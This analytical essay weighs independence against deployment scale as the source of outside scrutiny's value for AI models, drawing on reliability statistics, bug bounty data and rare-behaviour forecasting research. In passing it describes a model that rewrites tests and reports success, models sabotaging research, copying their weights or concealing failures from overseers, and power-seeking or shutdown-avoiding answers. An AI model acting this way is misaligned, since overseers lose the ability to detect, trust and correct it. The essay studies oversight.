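# Whether independence or deployment scale gives outside scrutiny of AI models its value

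## What outside scrutiny is and why the source of its value is disputed

AI companies test their models before release, but people outside those companies still find flaws that the tests missed. Outside scrutiny is any examination or use of a model by people who do not work for its developer. It includes a specialist who spends weeks trying to make a model misbehave and a student who notices that a chatbot agrees with everything she writes. The flaws discussed here are alignment flaws, which are tendencies of a model to act against what its developer or users intend, such as deceiving, flattering or cheating on a task. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, uses a slightly broader definition in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), which includes behaviour that conflicts with "relevant human values". One well-known alignment flaw appeared in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which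 flattered users so heavily that the company began withdrawing it after three days, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

There are two common explanations for why outsiders catch flaws that insiders miss. One is that outsiders are independent of the developer and have different interests and assumptions. The other is that a public product is used by a large number of very different people. A public release provides both advantages, so most accounts of an outsider catching a flaw fit either explanation equally well.

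### Deployment and the people outside

A company can deploy an AI model without releasing it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines deployment as making a system available for economically relevant use, whether by customers or by the company's own people. Internal deployment is use of a model by its developer's own staff and systems, whether or not the company ever releases it. External deployment gives the model to others, sometimes only a few. In April 2026, for example, the AI company Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to a group of trusted partners, as the newsletter Transformer reported in *The Pentagon is already suffering the consequences of banning Anthropic* (2026).

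Developers can use a model heavily without releasing it. Axios (2026), in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, described an Anthropic model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos and that staff used heavily for coding, agentic work (multi-step tasks that a model carries out on its own) and generating data. The company had no plans to release it, and told Axios that it routinely trains such exploratory versions. Anthropic sells other models to the public, but a developer that kept all its most capable models in-house and gave outsiders no access to them would be a closed project.

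Alignment flaws can do damage inside such a company too. The evaluation group METR pointed out in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that a model in internal use could sabotage the research it is helping with, or copy its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) off the company's hardware. A test the company runs just before release comes too late to prevent either.

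The outsiders are a mixed group. Ordinary users are by far the most numerous, and few of them are looking for flaws, though they know their own tasks well enough to notice some kinds of bad answer. Bug hunters look for flaws for money, reputation or amusement. Academics test models methodically and publish what they find, usually with no more access than a paying customer. Rival companies have the skill to find a model's faults and a reason to exaggerate them, so they are independent of the developer but not neutral.

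Third-party evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, test a model or review the developer's safety evidence, usually by agreement with the developer. They may receive privileged access, which lets them see things ordinary users can't, such as the model's reasoning, training data, weights or internal logs. Government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, do similar work with state backing. The last group is people harmed by a model, including some who never used it, such as a person a chatbot makes false claims about. People in this group have the strongest motive to complain, but they often know the least about what went wrong inside the system.

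### The case for independence and the case for scale

Independence of interests means the examiner gains nothing from the model looking safe or being released on time. An employee whose team has promised a launch date lacks this independence. An evaluator who earns the same fee whatever the verdict comes closer, but may still want to be hired again. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on developers' safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early.

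Independence of assumptions means that the examiner's beliefs, methods and habits differ from the developer's, so the two tend to miss different flaws. Researchers who designed a training method to stop a model from lying may attribute its false statements to ordinary error, while someone with less faith in the method would investigate. Brundage and colleagues cite work in organisational psychology on groupthink, the tendency of close teams to keep doubts quiet and explain warnings away. A former employee with no shares in the company may have independent interests and still hold all the developer's assumptions. A new recruit from another discipline may not share those assumptions, despite having an interest in the company's success.

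Scale also has two parts, volume and variety. Volume is the number of interactions a model has had. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), OpenAI put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week. If each of them held one conversation a week, a flaw that appears once in ten million conversations would still appear about fifty times a week. Variety is how widely the interactions differ in user, purpose and setting. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes how, in the early years of GPT-3, the company prepared for misleading political content and malware, then found people using the model for spam about dubious medical products and for role-play of racist fantasies. These were misuses by people, not alignment flaws, but they show how poorly a developer can foresee what the public will do with a model. A company's own coding agents could produce enormous volume with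 little variety if nearly all their work concerned the same body of code. Deployment scale means volume and variety together, as in a widely used public product.

OpenAI has argued for the value of scale for years. In the 2022 post, it said that deployment had taught it far more about safety and misuse than research alone could have. By 2025 it had made "iterative deployment" a general principle and claimed that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". The reasoning is that nobody can list in advance the situations in which a model will misbehave, and that a test covers only what its designer thought of. When Anthropic held back Mythos, OpenAI's Boaz Barak urged it to release at least a restricted version and wrote that "preserving models for internal deployment is risky" (quoted in Transformer). Developers can also learn from use without involving outsiders. In *Safety and alignment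 in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI reported that limited internal use had exposed failures its pre-deployment evaluations had missed.

The case for independence starts from the weaknesses of self-assessment. Brundage and colleagues say that developers have a limited ability to foresee the risks of their own systems and that their incentives discourage caution. As evidence that outsiders help, they cite the British and American government institutes, which tested models before release and found safety issues that the developers then fixed. Deployment scale cannot explain these findings, because the public had not yet used the models. The findings are weaker evidence for independence itself, because the institutes also brought expertise, and a skilled team inside the company might have found the same issues.

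Both positions suit the people who hold them. OpenAI earns money from releasing models, and several of the auditing paper's authors work for organisations that assess them. The camps also overlap. Miles Brundage is the first listed author of both OpenAI's 2022 post and the 2026 auditing paper. Fortune (2025) reported his criticism that OpenAI's 2025 statement favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Someone can believe that deployment teaches a great deal and still object to that burden of proof.

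### Kokotajlo's argument against secrecy

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, draws on both explanations in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He thought there was a good chance that somebody would train one before the end of the decade, and that it would by default stay secret for some months. He guessed that companies already took three to nine months to announce a new capability after it first appeared. He predicted that company leaders would want to extend this delay because they feared a public backlash, competitors and a government shutdown, and that they would meanwhile use the system to build stronger ones.

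Secrecy reduces the number of people who can look for flaws in a model. In Kokotajlo's account, a few dozen staff would have the job of finding out whether the latest models were aligned, and a similarly small group of executives and government officials would read their reports and decide which concerns to dismiss. He notes that some alignment failures lead a system to try to stop people from noticing and fixing them. Once a model is more capable than its overseers and has wide permissions, a single failure of this kind could be catastrophic, and he expected hurried, largely automated development to produce at least a few. He thought the most likely outcome was a misaligned superhuman system that the people in charge believe is aligned, perhaps because they are motivated to think they have not been taking huge risks. He also feared that even an aligned system would give the same small group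 unprecedented power, but that concern does not depend on who finds the flaws.

Under his remedy, companies could keep their weights private but would disclose how capable their best internal models are and publish a safety case, a document explaining why they think they are not endangering the public. They would also give at least ten thousand external researchers access to every model still in internal use, through a heavily monitored API (an interface for sending requests to a model). The researchers would do alignment research and red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave.

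Kokotajlo expected this to bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the safety cases, the search for misalignment and technical research. He also wanted to correct for bias. He conceded that the "same tiny group of biased people" would still make the decisions, but a more representative range of voices would inform them. Hostile actors would learn some things sooner, but he thought people exaggerated this drawback because foreign rivals would probably find out anyway. As an example, he said that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did.

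Ten thousand researchers outnumber a few dozen staff by a few hundred to one, which is within his range. But in the spring of 2025, ChatGPT had 50,000 weekly users for each of those researchers. Researchers can automate their queries, so the gap in query volume may be much smaller than the gap in headcount. The gap in variety is harder to close, because people who study AI do not ask a model for help with divorces, tax disputes and half-finished novels the way the public does.

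People who favour outside access have not settled how few outsiders would be enough. *Model access for third-parties* (2026), an essay mostly about letting safety groups use the best models for their own work, says that three to five organisations might capture most of the value, or that returns might diminish slowly as many more are added. *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026), a later post from Kokotajlo's group, guesses that access for a limited set of partners misses most of the benefits of public release. It counts wider public awareness and a broader spread of power among those benefits, as well as a better understanding of the models, so the guess does not settle how many people it takes to find flaws.

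### Four steps from flaw to repair

"Brainpower" conflates several things that help in different ways. For example, a coding model might sometimes rewrite the tests when it cannot get a program to pass them, then announce success. For this flaw to be fixed, someone first has to trigger it by giving the model a job with a test that is hard to pass. Someone has to recognise the flaw, and many users will see that the tests pass and move on. That person then has to report it, to the developer or in public. Finally, the developer has to act on the report rather than dispute it or decide that a fix would cost too much.

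A simple model combines the four steps:

P(repair) = a × (1 − e^(−N·q·f·r))

Here N is the number of interactions, q is the share of them in the context where the flaw can appear, and f is the failure rate in that context. The chance that someone recognises and reports a given failure is r, and the chance that the developer then acts is a. Each interaction produces a report with probability q·f·r, so N interactions produce N·q·f·r reports on average. When q·f·r is small, the chance of no report is very nearly e^(−N·q·f·r). The chance of at least one report is then very nearly 1 − e^(−N·q·f·r), and multiplying this by a gives the chance of repair.

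As a hypothetical example, suppose the coding model does a million jobs, one in a thousand has a stubborn test, and the model cheats on one in a hundred of those. It would cheat about ten times. If users recognise and report one cheat in a hundred, and the developer acts on half of the reports it gets, it is unlikely to fix the problem.

| Change to the example | Expected reports | P(repair) |
|---|---|---|
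| None | 0.1 | 5% |
| Ten times the share of jobs with a stubborn test (q) | 1 | 32% |
| Ten times the chance of recognition and report (r) | 1 | 32% |
| A hundred times the jobs (N) | 10 | 50% |
| Developer always acts (a = 1) | 0.1 | 10% |
| A hundred times the jobs, and developer always acts | 10 | nearly 100% |

While reports are scarce, a tenfold increase in N, q or r has the same effect, so each can substitute for the others. Once reports are plentiful, the chance of repair can rise only if a does, because more use cannot push it above a. If q is zero because nobody with access ever creates the triggering context, no amount of use will help.

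Volume raises N, and variety raises q for flaws that appear in settings the developer's staff seldom create. Independence mainly raises r and a. An examiner with different assumptions is more likely to recognise the cheating as cheating, and one with different interests is more likely to report it. An outsider who can publish the finding also gives the developer a reason to act. But independence can raise q too, because people with unfamiliar habits try unfamiliar things, and scale can raise a, because a company is usually more likely to act on a thousand complaints than on one.

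The formula also assumes that people judge separate occurrences independently. If everyone on a staff believes that rewriting a test is a legitimate shortcut, the hundredth person to see it happen will miss the flaw for the same reason as the first, and the formula will overstate the chance of repair. The self-concealing failures that worry Kokotajlo add another difficulty, because when a model hides its conduct well, r falls towards zero for every observer at once.

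If the value of outside scrutiny comes mainly from independence, a closed project could recover much of it by giving a few outside examiners privileged access, without releasing anything. If the value comes mainly from scale, a few examiners cannot replace public users, and the project would have to get volume and variety from its own internal use or accept that some flaws will stay hidden.

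## How many interactions it takes to see a rare flaw

The case for volume is that rare flaws take many interactions to appear. If a flaw appears in a share p of all interactions (p is q × f in the formula above), the chance that N independent interactions pass without it is about e^(−N·p), by the same approximation as in that formula. This chance falls to 5% when N·p equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 3, so a 95% chance of at least one appearance takes about 3/p interactions. A flaw that appears once in 10,000 interactions therefore needs about 30,000 of them. Ten thousand would give only a 63% chance.

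Conversely, if a flaw doesn't appear in n interactions, an observer can be 95% confident that its rate is below 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug companies use this "rule of 3" for side effects that never appeared in their trials. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers liver failure, the company can conclude only that the risk is probably below 1 in 1,000.

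The table below applies the rule to a test suite, a company's staff and a public product. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical test sets at hundreds to thousands of queries and public use at billions of queries a day. The table assumes 1,000 test queries and a round one billion public interactions a day. The staff figure is invented and assumes 5,000 employees who each use the model 20 times a day.

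| Rate of the flaw | Interactions for a 95% chance | Chance that 1,000 test queries show it | Time for staff (100,000 a day, invented) | Time for the public (1 billion a day, assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 63% | 43 minutes | under a second |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 10% | 7 hours | 3 seconds |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 1% | 3 days | 26 seconds |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 0.1% | 30 days | 4 minutes |
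| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 0.01% | 300 days | 43 minutes |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 0.001% | 8 years | 7 hours |

The rarest flaw in the table would appear about ten times a day in public use but about once every three years in use by staff, and by then the company would probably have replaced the model.

These figures show when the flaw is likely to appear, not when someone is likely to report it. If people recognise and report one appearance in a hundred, every waiting time becomes a hundred times longer, and the last row becomes a month for the public and about 800 years for the staff. A test suite avoids most of this delay because a person or an automated grader checks every answer. The table also assumes that the flaw is equally common in all three settings, which is often false because different groups of users ask for different things.

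If the company's automated agents made 100 million calls a day (also an invented figure), they would have a 95% chance of encountering the rarest flaw within three days. Heavier use makes a rare flaw more likely to appear, whoever the users are.

### What software testing can establish

Software engineers faced the same problem decades ago. The most quoted safety requirement for airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked whether anyone could show that complex software met such a standard.

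They considered the best possible test result, a run of t₀ hours without failure. They assumed that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate, and that the observer starts with no belief about that rate. The chance that the software survives another t hours is then t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the software therefore has an even chance of surviving another 1,000. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the tester needs a billion failure-free hours first, or about 114,000 years. To be 95% sure, the tester needs 19 times as many failure-free hours as the period ahead.

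An observer who starts out confident in the software needs less testing, but most of the assurance then comes from the initial confidence. Littlewood and Strigini showed that a developer's record of success with the same methods does only a little to justify that confidence. If a method has succeeded in all of n past projects, and nothing else is known about it, the expected chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the expected chance that the next one fails is still 1 in 12.

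In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stood by their main conclusion. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but it was now uncertain whether the test equipment could be trusted, including the "oracle" that decides whether an output is correct. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit, since the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. An AI developer has the same difficulty when it generates millions of test conversations and grades them automatically. It can match the volume of public use, but it has to trust that the grader is accurate and the conversations are realistic.

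Repairing faults as they appear makes software more reliable, but slowly. Littlewood and Strigini gave the example of a military-style command and control system under test. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, and the remaining ones cause failures increasingly rarely. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

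*Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* (Brady, Anderson and Ball, 1999) explains mathematically why progress is so slow. A bug that causes failures at rate ε survives t random tests with probability e^(−εt), so any one bug is unlikely to survive once t is well above 1/ε. But a large program contains bugs with a very wide range of failure rates. After t tests, most bugs with rates far above 1/t are gone, and those with rates far below 1/t hardly ever cause a failure, so most of the remaining failures come from bugs with rates near 1/t.

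If the number of bugs per unit of rate is k/ε, which means an equal number in each tenfold band, the failure rate of the whole program is

E(t) = ∫ ε · (k/ε) · e^(−εt) dε ≈ k/t

Measurements of bugs in commercial software roughly fit this distribution. Ten times as much testing makes failures ten times rarer, and each tenfold increase removes about the same number of bugs. The "Murphy's law" of the title is that testing removes the fewest bugs consistent with the tests the program has passed.

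This is probably the strongest theoretical argument for deployment scale. If the k/t rule applied to a language model, a public product with 10,000 times the staff's daily use could become as reliable in a day as the staff could make it in 27 years. But the rule assumes that every failure leads to a clean repair. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that in some large systems repairs eventually do as much harm as good. The assumption is weaker still for a language model, because retraining it to remove one behavior can change others. The rule also covers only the kinds of use that the testers try. Brady and colleagues noted that after one tester has made software seem reliable, a second often quickly finds important bugs in it.

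### When access makes no difference

Ross Anderson, a Cambridge security researcher who co-wrote the k/t paper, used the rule to study whether publishing a program's source code makes it more secure. Supporters argued that more people could then find and fix vulnerabilities, and opponents replied that attackers could find them too. *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (Anderson, 2002) showed that under ideal conditions the two effects cancel.

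Suppose that hiding the source code makes every bug λ times harder to find. Defenders who run t tests then find only as many bugs as t/λ tests would find with open source. If the source were then opened, the remaining bugs would cause failures at a rate of k/(t/λ), or λk/t, where k is a constant. But attackers also find each bug λ times harder to trigger, so their success rate is λk/t divided by λ, or k/t. This is the same rate as for a system that was open from the start, so open and closed systems end up equally secure.

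A closed system in Anderson's sense can still have millions of outside users, unlike a closed AI project. In his example, dozens of insiders test a commercial program for a year with the source code, and then tens of thousands of outsiders test the program without it. Even if bugs are a hundred times harder for the outsiders to find, their greater total effort soon outweighs the insiders' work. This suggests that a few AI evaluators with privileged access could not match the public unless their access made each query enormously more productive, which is possible for some flaws. An evaluator who deliberately creates a triggering situation a thousand times as often as users do, and recognises the flaw a hundred times as reliably, gets as much from each query as the public gets from 100,000.

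The equivalence depends on assumptions that Anderson set out in a 2005 chapter, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*. There must be enough bugs for statistics to apply, the bugs must be independent, testers must find them at random, and the developer must fix them immediately. He thought the interesting cases were those where these conditions fail:

- **Delays and costs.** When a researcher publishes a new kind of attack, it may be easier to check open code for the weakness than closed code. Repairs also take time. One study found that IBM fixed mainframe bugs the eighth time customers reported them.
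- **The vendor's behaviour.** Some vendors released repairs only after television coverage forced them to. One used up a nine-month grace period arguing internally about which department was to blame.
- **The testers.** People test what interests them, not a random sample. Evaluators whom the vendor pays often find far fewer flaws than hostile outsiders, and users may leave the work of reporting to one another.
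- **Large numbers of rare bugs.** A system with a million bugs, each of which causes a failure once in a billion hours, fails about once in 1,000 hours. An attacker needs to find only one of them, but a defender who searches for a million hours has only about a 0.1% chance of finding that particular bug first.

Anderson also offered some evidence against relying on volume alone. Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users as GNU/Linux, so the k/t rule would predict a similar advantage in reliability. Yet both had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year. He inferred that differences in the original code and in the effectiveness of testing had offset the expected advantage. The comparison shows no sign that reliability improved in proportion to the number of users, though reported vulnerabilities are a crude measure because a popular system also attracts more people looking for them.

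His example of many rare bugs also matters for alignment flaws. A model that deceives users once in 1,000 conversations might do so in response to a million different triggers, each extremely rare. The public would see deception almost immediately, but repairing only the reported cases would barely change the overall rate. To reduce it substantially, the developer would need to find what the cases had in common.

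### Forecasting from a small test

Volume would matter much less if a developer could test a thousand queries and calculate from the results what a billion would produce. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried to do this.

Their method relies on the fact that a language model can give different answers to the same query. They chose a behaviour, such as giving instructions for making chlorine gas, and defined a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a randomly sampled answer shows that behaviour. A query with a low elicitation probability can still be dangerous if enough people send it. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this by sending 313 harmful requests to several small models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. After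 10,000 answers to each, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74%.

When a model refuses a query, an ordinary test records only the refusal, but the elicitation probability also shows how close the model came to complying, which makes a forecast possible. Much of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. The highest probability in a sample of n queries should be roughly the level that one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues therefore needed to estimate how that level rises as n grows.

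They first converted each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values, shows that the upper tails of many different distributions approach one of three standard shapes. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a nearly straight line as the score rises. If s is the score that one query in n exceeds, then

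log(1/n) = a·s + b

where a and b are constants and a is negative. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore adds a fixed amount to the highest expected score. The theory does not guarantee that elicitation probabilities will follow this pattern. Jones and colleagues had theoretical reasons to expect it, and then checked whether it held.

They made a forecast by measuring the elicitation probabilities of a few hundred queries, fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores and extending it to a larger number of queries. Suppose, as an invented example, that the highest probability is one in a million (10⁻⁶) among 100 queries and one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If the scores follow a straight line, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, to about −2.7 at 10,000 and −1.8 at 100,000. The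 worst of 100,000 queries would then produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time, even though no query in the original test did so more than once in 10,000 answers.

For the main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries, then compared the forecasts with the actual values for two Claude models and their base versions. Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because calculating it takes little compute.

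Across all these settings, the forecast for the worst query fell within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, this rose to 86%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The average error was still a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off.

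The researchers also tested alignment flaws more directly. They wrote 100,000 sets of background instructions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and gave it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. On average, the forecast of the highest probability of a misaligned answer was off by 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. The error rose to 0.14 when no instructions in the small sample had made the misaligned answer the more likely one. Developers most need a forecast in these cases. The model's answers to multiple-choice questions also may not match what it does in real tasks.

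In all these experiments, the simulated deployments were at most about a thousand times larger than the tests. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion public ones is a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues expected the method to extend that far but lacked the resources to check. They fitted the line to only ten points, so a small error in its slope could become a large error in the forecast.

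Later researchers have found ways to measure rare behaviour from fewer answers. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then corrected for how much more likely the altered model was to give each answer. They could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers, whereas ordinary sampling would need 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing one harmful answer. The method requires access to the model's internals. They also found that harmless-looking changes to a query's wording could change its risk by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate figure for one wording may be badly wrong for another.

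Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used a method that needs only a model's answers and breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. If one prompt in ten produces a fairly long answer, and one in ten of those produces a much longer one, six such steps reach an event with a probability of one in a million. With as few as 200 queries, they could estimate how often models would produce extremely long outputs. But the method only works for behaviour that comes in degrees, because each step must be measurably closer to the rare event. It also uses artificially generated prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warned against reading its results as rates in real use.

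### The cost of searching for examples

A developer also needs examples of a rare flaw to learn what triggers it and how to fix it. It could wait for them to appear or search for them deliberately. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) measured how well deliberate search works in *PosteriorBench*. They collected a billion answers from a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, with 50 million for each of 20 ordinary prompts. They then labelled the answers for seven simple behaviours, such as swearing or switching to Chinese characters, and chose 21 combinations of prompt and behaviour with rates from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. Because they had naturally occurring examples of each, they could check whether a search method produced similar ones or forced the model to misbehave in unnatural ways.

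No method produced realistic examples with little computation. Instructing the model to show the behaviour, or steering its internal activity towards it, took little computation, but the examples remained unlike the genuine ones and improved little beyond about 100,000 runs of the model. In one case, steering a model towards swearing produced mostly gibberish. Training the model on genuine examples eventually worked better, but it caught up with instructing and steering only after about a million runs. A million ordinary answers would contain about ten genuine examples of even the rarest behaviour in the benchmark, so training saved little computation.

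The full benchmark covers only short answers from a small model. In smaller experiments, the low-compute methods also performed poorly on models with about 30 billion parameters, and every method did worse on behaviours that need judgement to recognise. One such behaviour was direct encouragement to commit suicide, which the small model produced about twice in 10,000 answers to a particular prompt. Even explicit instructions to produce such encouragement did not raise the rate to 10% in any run. Low-compute search can be useful for showing that a flaw is possible, since one crude example may be enough, but it is a poor substitute for a large number of interactions when a developer needs to know what the flaw looks like in practice.

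### What a calculation has to start from

All these methods need a description of the flaw before they begin. Jones and colleagues needed a test for whether an answer showed the behaviour, Angell and colleagues a judge of harm, and Eshra and colleagues a scale of severity. One of the behaviours in PosteriorBench is mentioning goblins, which stands for a real unwanted habit of language models. Anyone is unlikely to have written a test for that habit before somebody noticed it, but a user who finds goblins in a book review can complain without having anticipated them.

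The forecasts also require test queries that resemble the ones the model will receive. Jones and colleagues assumed that test and deployment queries came from the same distribution, but noted that attackers adapt and that people find new uses for more capable models. A developer with a released product can sample queries from past conversations, or replay those conversations with a new model, while a developer without one has to guess what the public would ask. If the guess is wrong, the forecast can be precise and still miss the flaw.

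## Why varied users reveal flaws that many similar users do not

A developer's staff and automated agents can use a model as much as the public does and still never create the situation in which a flaw appears. Suppose, with invented figures, that the public has 30 million conversations with one copy of a model and the developer's staff have 30 million with another. In 1 in 1,000 conversations with a distressed user, the model endorses whatever bleak conclusion the user has reached. Conversations with distressed users make up 1 in 1,000 of the public's but only 1 in a million of the staff's, because people seldom discuss private troubles with a tool they use at work.

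| | Public | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions | 30 million | 30 million |
| Conversations with a distressed user | 30,000 | 30 |
| Expected appearances of the flaw | 30 | 0.03 |
| Chance of at least one appearance | nearly 100% | 3% |
| Interactions for a 95% chance (3/p) | 3 million | 3 billion |

At 100,000 interactions a day, the staff would need about 82 years to reach 3 billion. Automated agents could reach that number much sooner, but agents that only exchange code don't talk with distressed people.

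The staff would have the advantage in finding other flaws. If long coding jobs made up half of the staff's interactions and 1 in 100 of the public's, the staff would meet a flaw in those jobs fifty times as often per interaction. Variety is valuable because nobody knows in advance which kind of conversation contains the flaw.

Suppose two groups of users each have 30 million interactions with a model. There are 1,000 kinds of conversation, and a flaw affects one of them, chosen at random, where it appears in 1 of every 1,000 interactions. The varied group spreads its interactions evenly, with 30,000 of each kind, so it is almost certain to see the flaw and will see it about 30 times. The uniform group has only ten kinds of conversation, with 3 million interactions of each, so it has a 1% chance of seeing the flaw about 3,000 times and a 99% chance of never seeing it. The varied group is therefore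 far more likely to find the flaw, even though the average number of appearances is 30 for both groups. If the uniform group does see the flaw, it will have far more examples from which to work out the cause.

### Newcomers in bug bounty programmes

In a bug bounty programme, a company pays outsiders who report security flaws in its products. The payment records allow a rough test of whether different people find different flaws. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) studied the date and size of each reward up to February 2016 in 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a platform that runs them for many companies. They were testing a suggestion by Brady, Anderson and Ball that each tester has slightly different skills and habits, and so puts the software in a slightly different environment.

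Their model starts with one researcher in one programme. Each time the researcher finds a bug, the chance of finding another is multiplied by β, a constant below 1. In the data, the chance of a kth find fell roughly as k^(−1.85), which makes second finds about 3.6 times rarer than first finds and tenth finds about 70 times rarer. If a constant β were fitted to the first drop, it would make tenth finds far rarer than that. The slower decline in the data suggests that a few researchers keep finding bugs long after most have stopped.

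The researchers had a financial reason to switch programmes. Within one programme, total rewards rose with the number of finds, but too slowly to offset the falling chance of another, so the expected payoff from staying declined. When Maillart and colleagues counted each person's finds across all programmes, the chance of a further find fell much more slowly, as k^(−1.05), and the expected payoff rose slightly. Each new programme launched in a given month was associated with about one fewer report to each existing programme.

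The number of bugs found in a programme grew slightly faster than the number of researchers, h. It scaled as h^1.10, so a programme with ten times as many researchers found nearly 13 times as many bugs. This is much faster growth than the k/t rule predicts for random testing. If the additional researchers had repeated the same kind of test, finds should have levelled off.

However, the comparison is between programmes, and a company with a lot of faulty software probably attracts more researchers. Maillart and colleagues also had no record of the hours people spent, and they couldn't tell whether a researcher had run out of ideas or had left for easier money elsewhere. A higher reward would keep only the second kind searching.

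They nevertheless advised companies to focus on recruiting new participants rather than keeping those who had already done well. They criticised Uber for using its 2016 programme to identify and hire the best researchers. Hiring makes sense if one good researcher can replace another, but the results suggested that each finds bugs the others would miss.

### The Hong-Page theorem

Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, make a bolder claim, which they sum up as "diversity trumps ability". Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, attacks the claim but gives a small example in which it holds.

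Suppose two solvers work on a problem with four possible answers, worth 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The stronger solver can move from 0.25 to 0.5 and from 0.75 to 1, but gets stuck at 0.5. The weaker solver can only move from 0.5 to 0.75. From a random starting answer, the stronger solver averages 0.75 and the weaker one about 0.69. Two copies of the stronger solver still average 0.75, because both get stuck at 0.5. If the stronger and weaker solvers take turns, they always reach the best answer.

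Hong and Page's theorem extends this to large groups. They assumed that no solver ever makes an answer worse, that no solver reaches the best answer from every starting point, that every answer short of the best can be improved by at least one solver, and that one solver has a higher average than all the others. They drew solvers at random from a pool, with repeats allowed. For suitable group sizes, a random group will do better than an equally large group of the best performers from a much bigger draw. The random group contains every kind of solver, so some member can always improve an answer that falls short of the best. The top performers are all copies of the single best solver, so they get stuck at the same answers.

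In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Thompson (2014) objected that the theorem is hardly a discovery. She illustrated the proof with a die whose six faces stand for six solvers. Fifty throws will almost certainly include all six solvers, while the best 50 of 10,000 throws will almost certainly all be the best solver, and 50 copies of that solver do no better than one. The theorem therefore amounts to the claim that all the solvers together beat one, under assumptions that guarantee the full group succeeds and one solver sometimes fails. Thompson also found that the theorem is false as stated, because it needs the further condition that no two answers have the same value. The proof also relies on a pool with many copies of each solver, which an employer choosing among applicants doesn't have.

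Hong and Page had also run a simulation without clones. They placed 2,000 random values on a circle and gave each solver three fixed distances at which to look ahead for a higher value. Working together, the ten best solvers from a pool of 6,840 averaged 93.5 out of 100, and ten random ones averaged 96.1. In a smaller pool, the random group led by about 2 points with ten solvers and about 1 point with twenty. The solvers differed little in ability. In one run with the smaller pool, the best averaged 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3, so a random group lost very little by including weak members.

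Thompson reproduced Hong and Page's result but attributed it to randomness. When she built groups whose members were as different as possible by Hong and Page's measure, they did worse than the median of 200 random groups. But there is good reason to doubt her test, because the measure compares solvers' lists position by position. It treats (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) as completely different, although solvers with those lists get stuck at exactly the same points. A group can therefore score highly on this measure even if its members can't help each other.

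The simulation's result also depends on assigning values to answers at random. When neighbouring answers have similar values, as in many real problems, groups of the best performers do better, though a larger pool of search methods can favour varied groups again. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, a replication of the simulations, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models do not reliably show when. Romaniega offers a rival theorem in which ability wins once clones are excluded. Barrett (2025), in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, argues that critics were wrong to dismiss the original theorem as irrelevant to real democracies. Mayo-Wilson draws a modest lesson from it, that the best individuals make the best team for some tasks, such as a relay race, but not for all.

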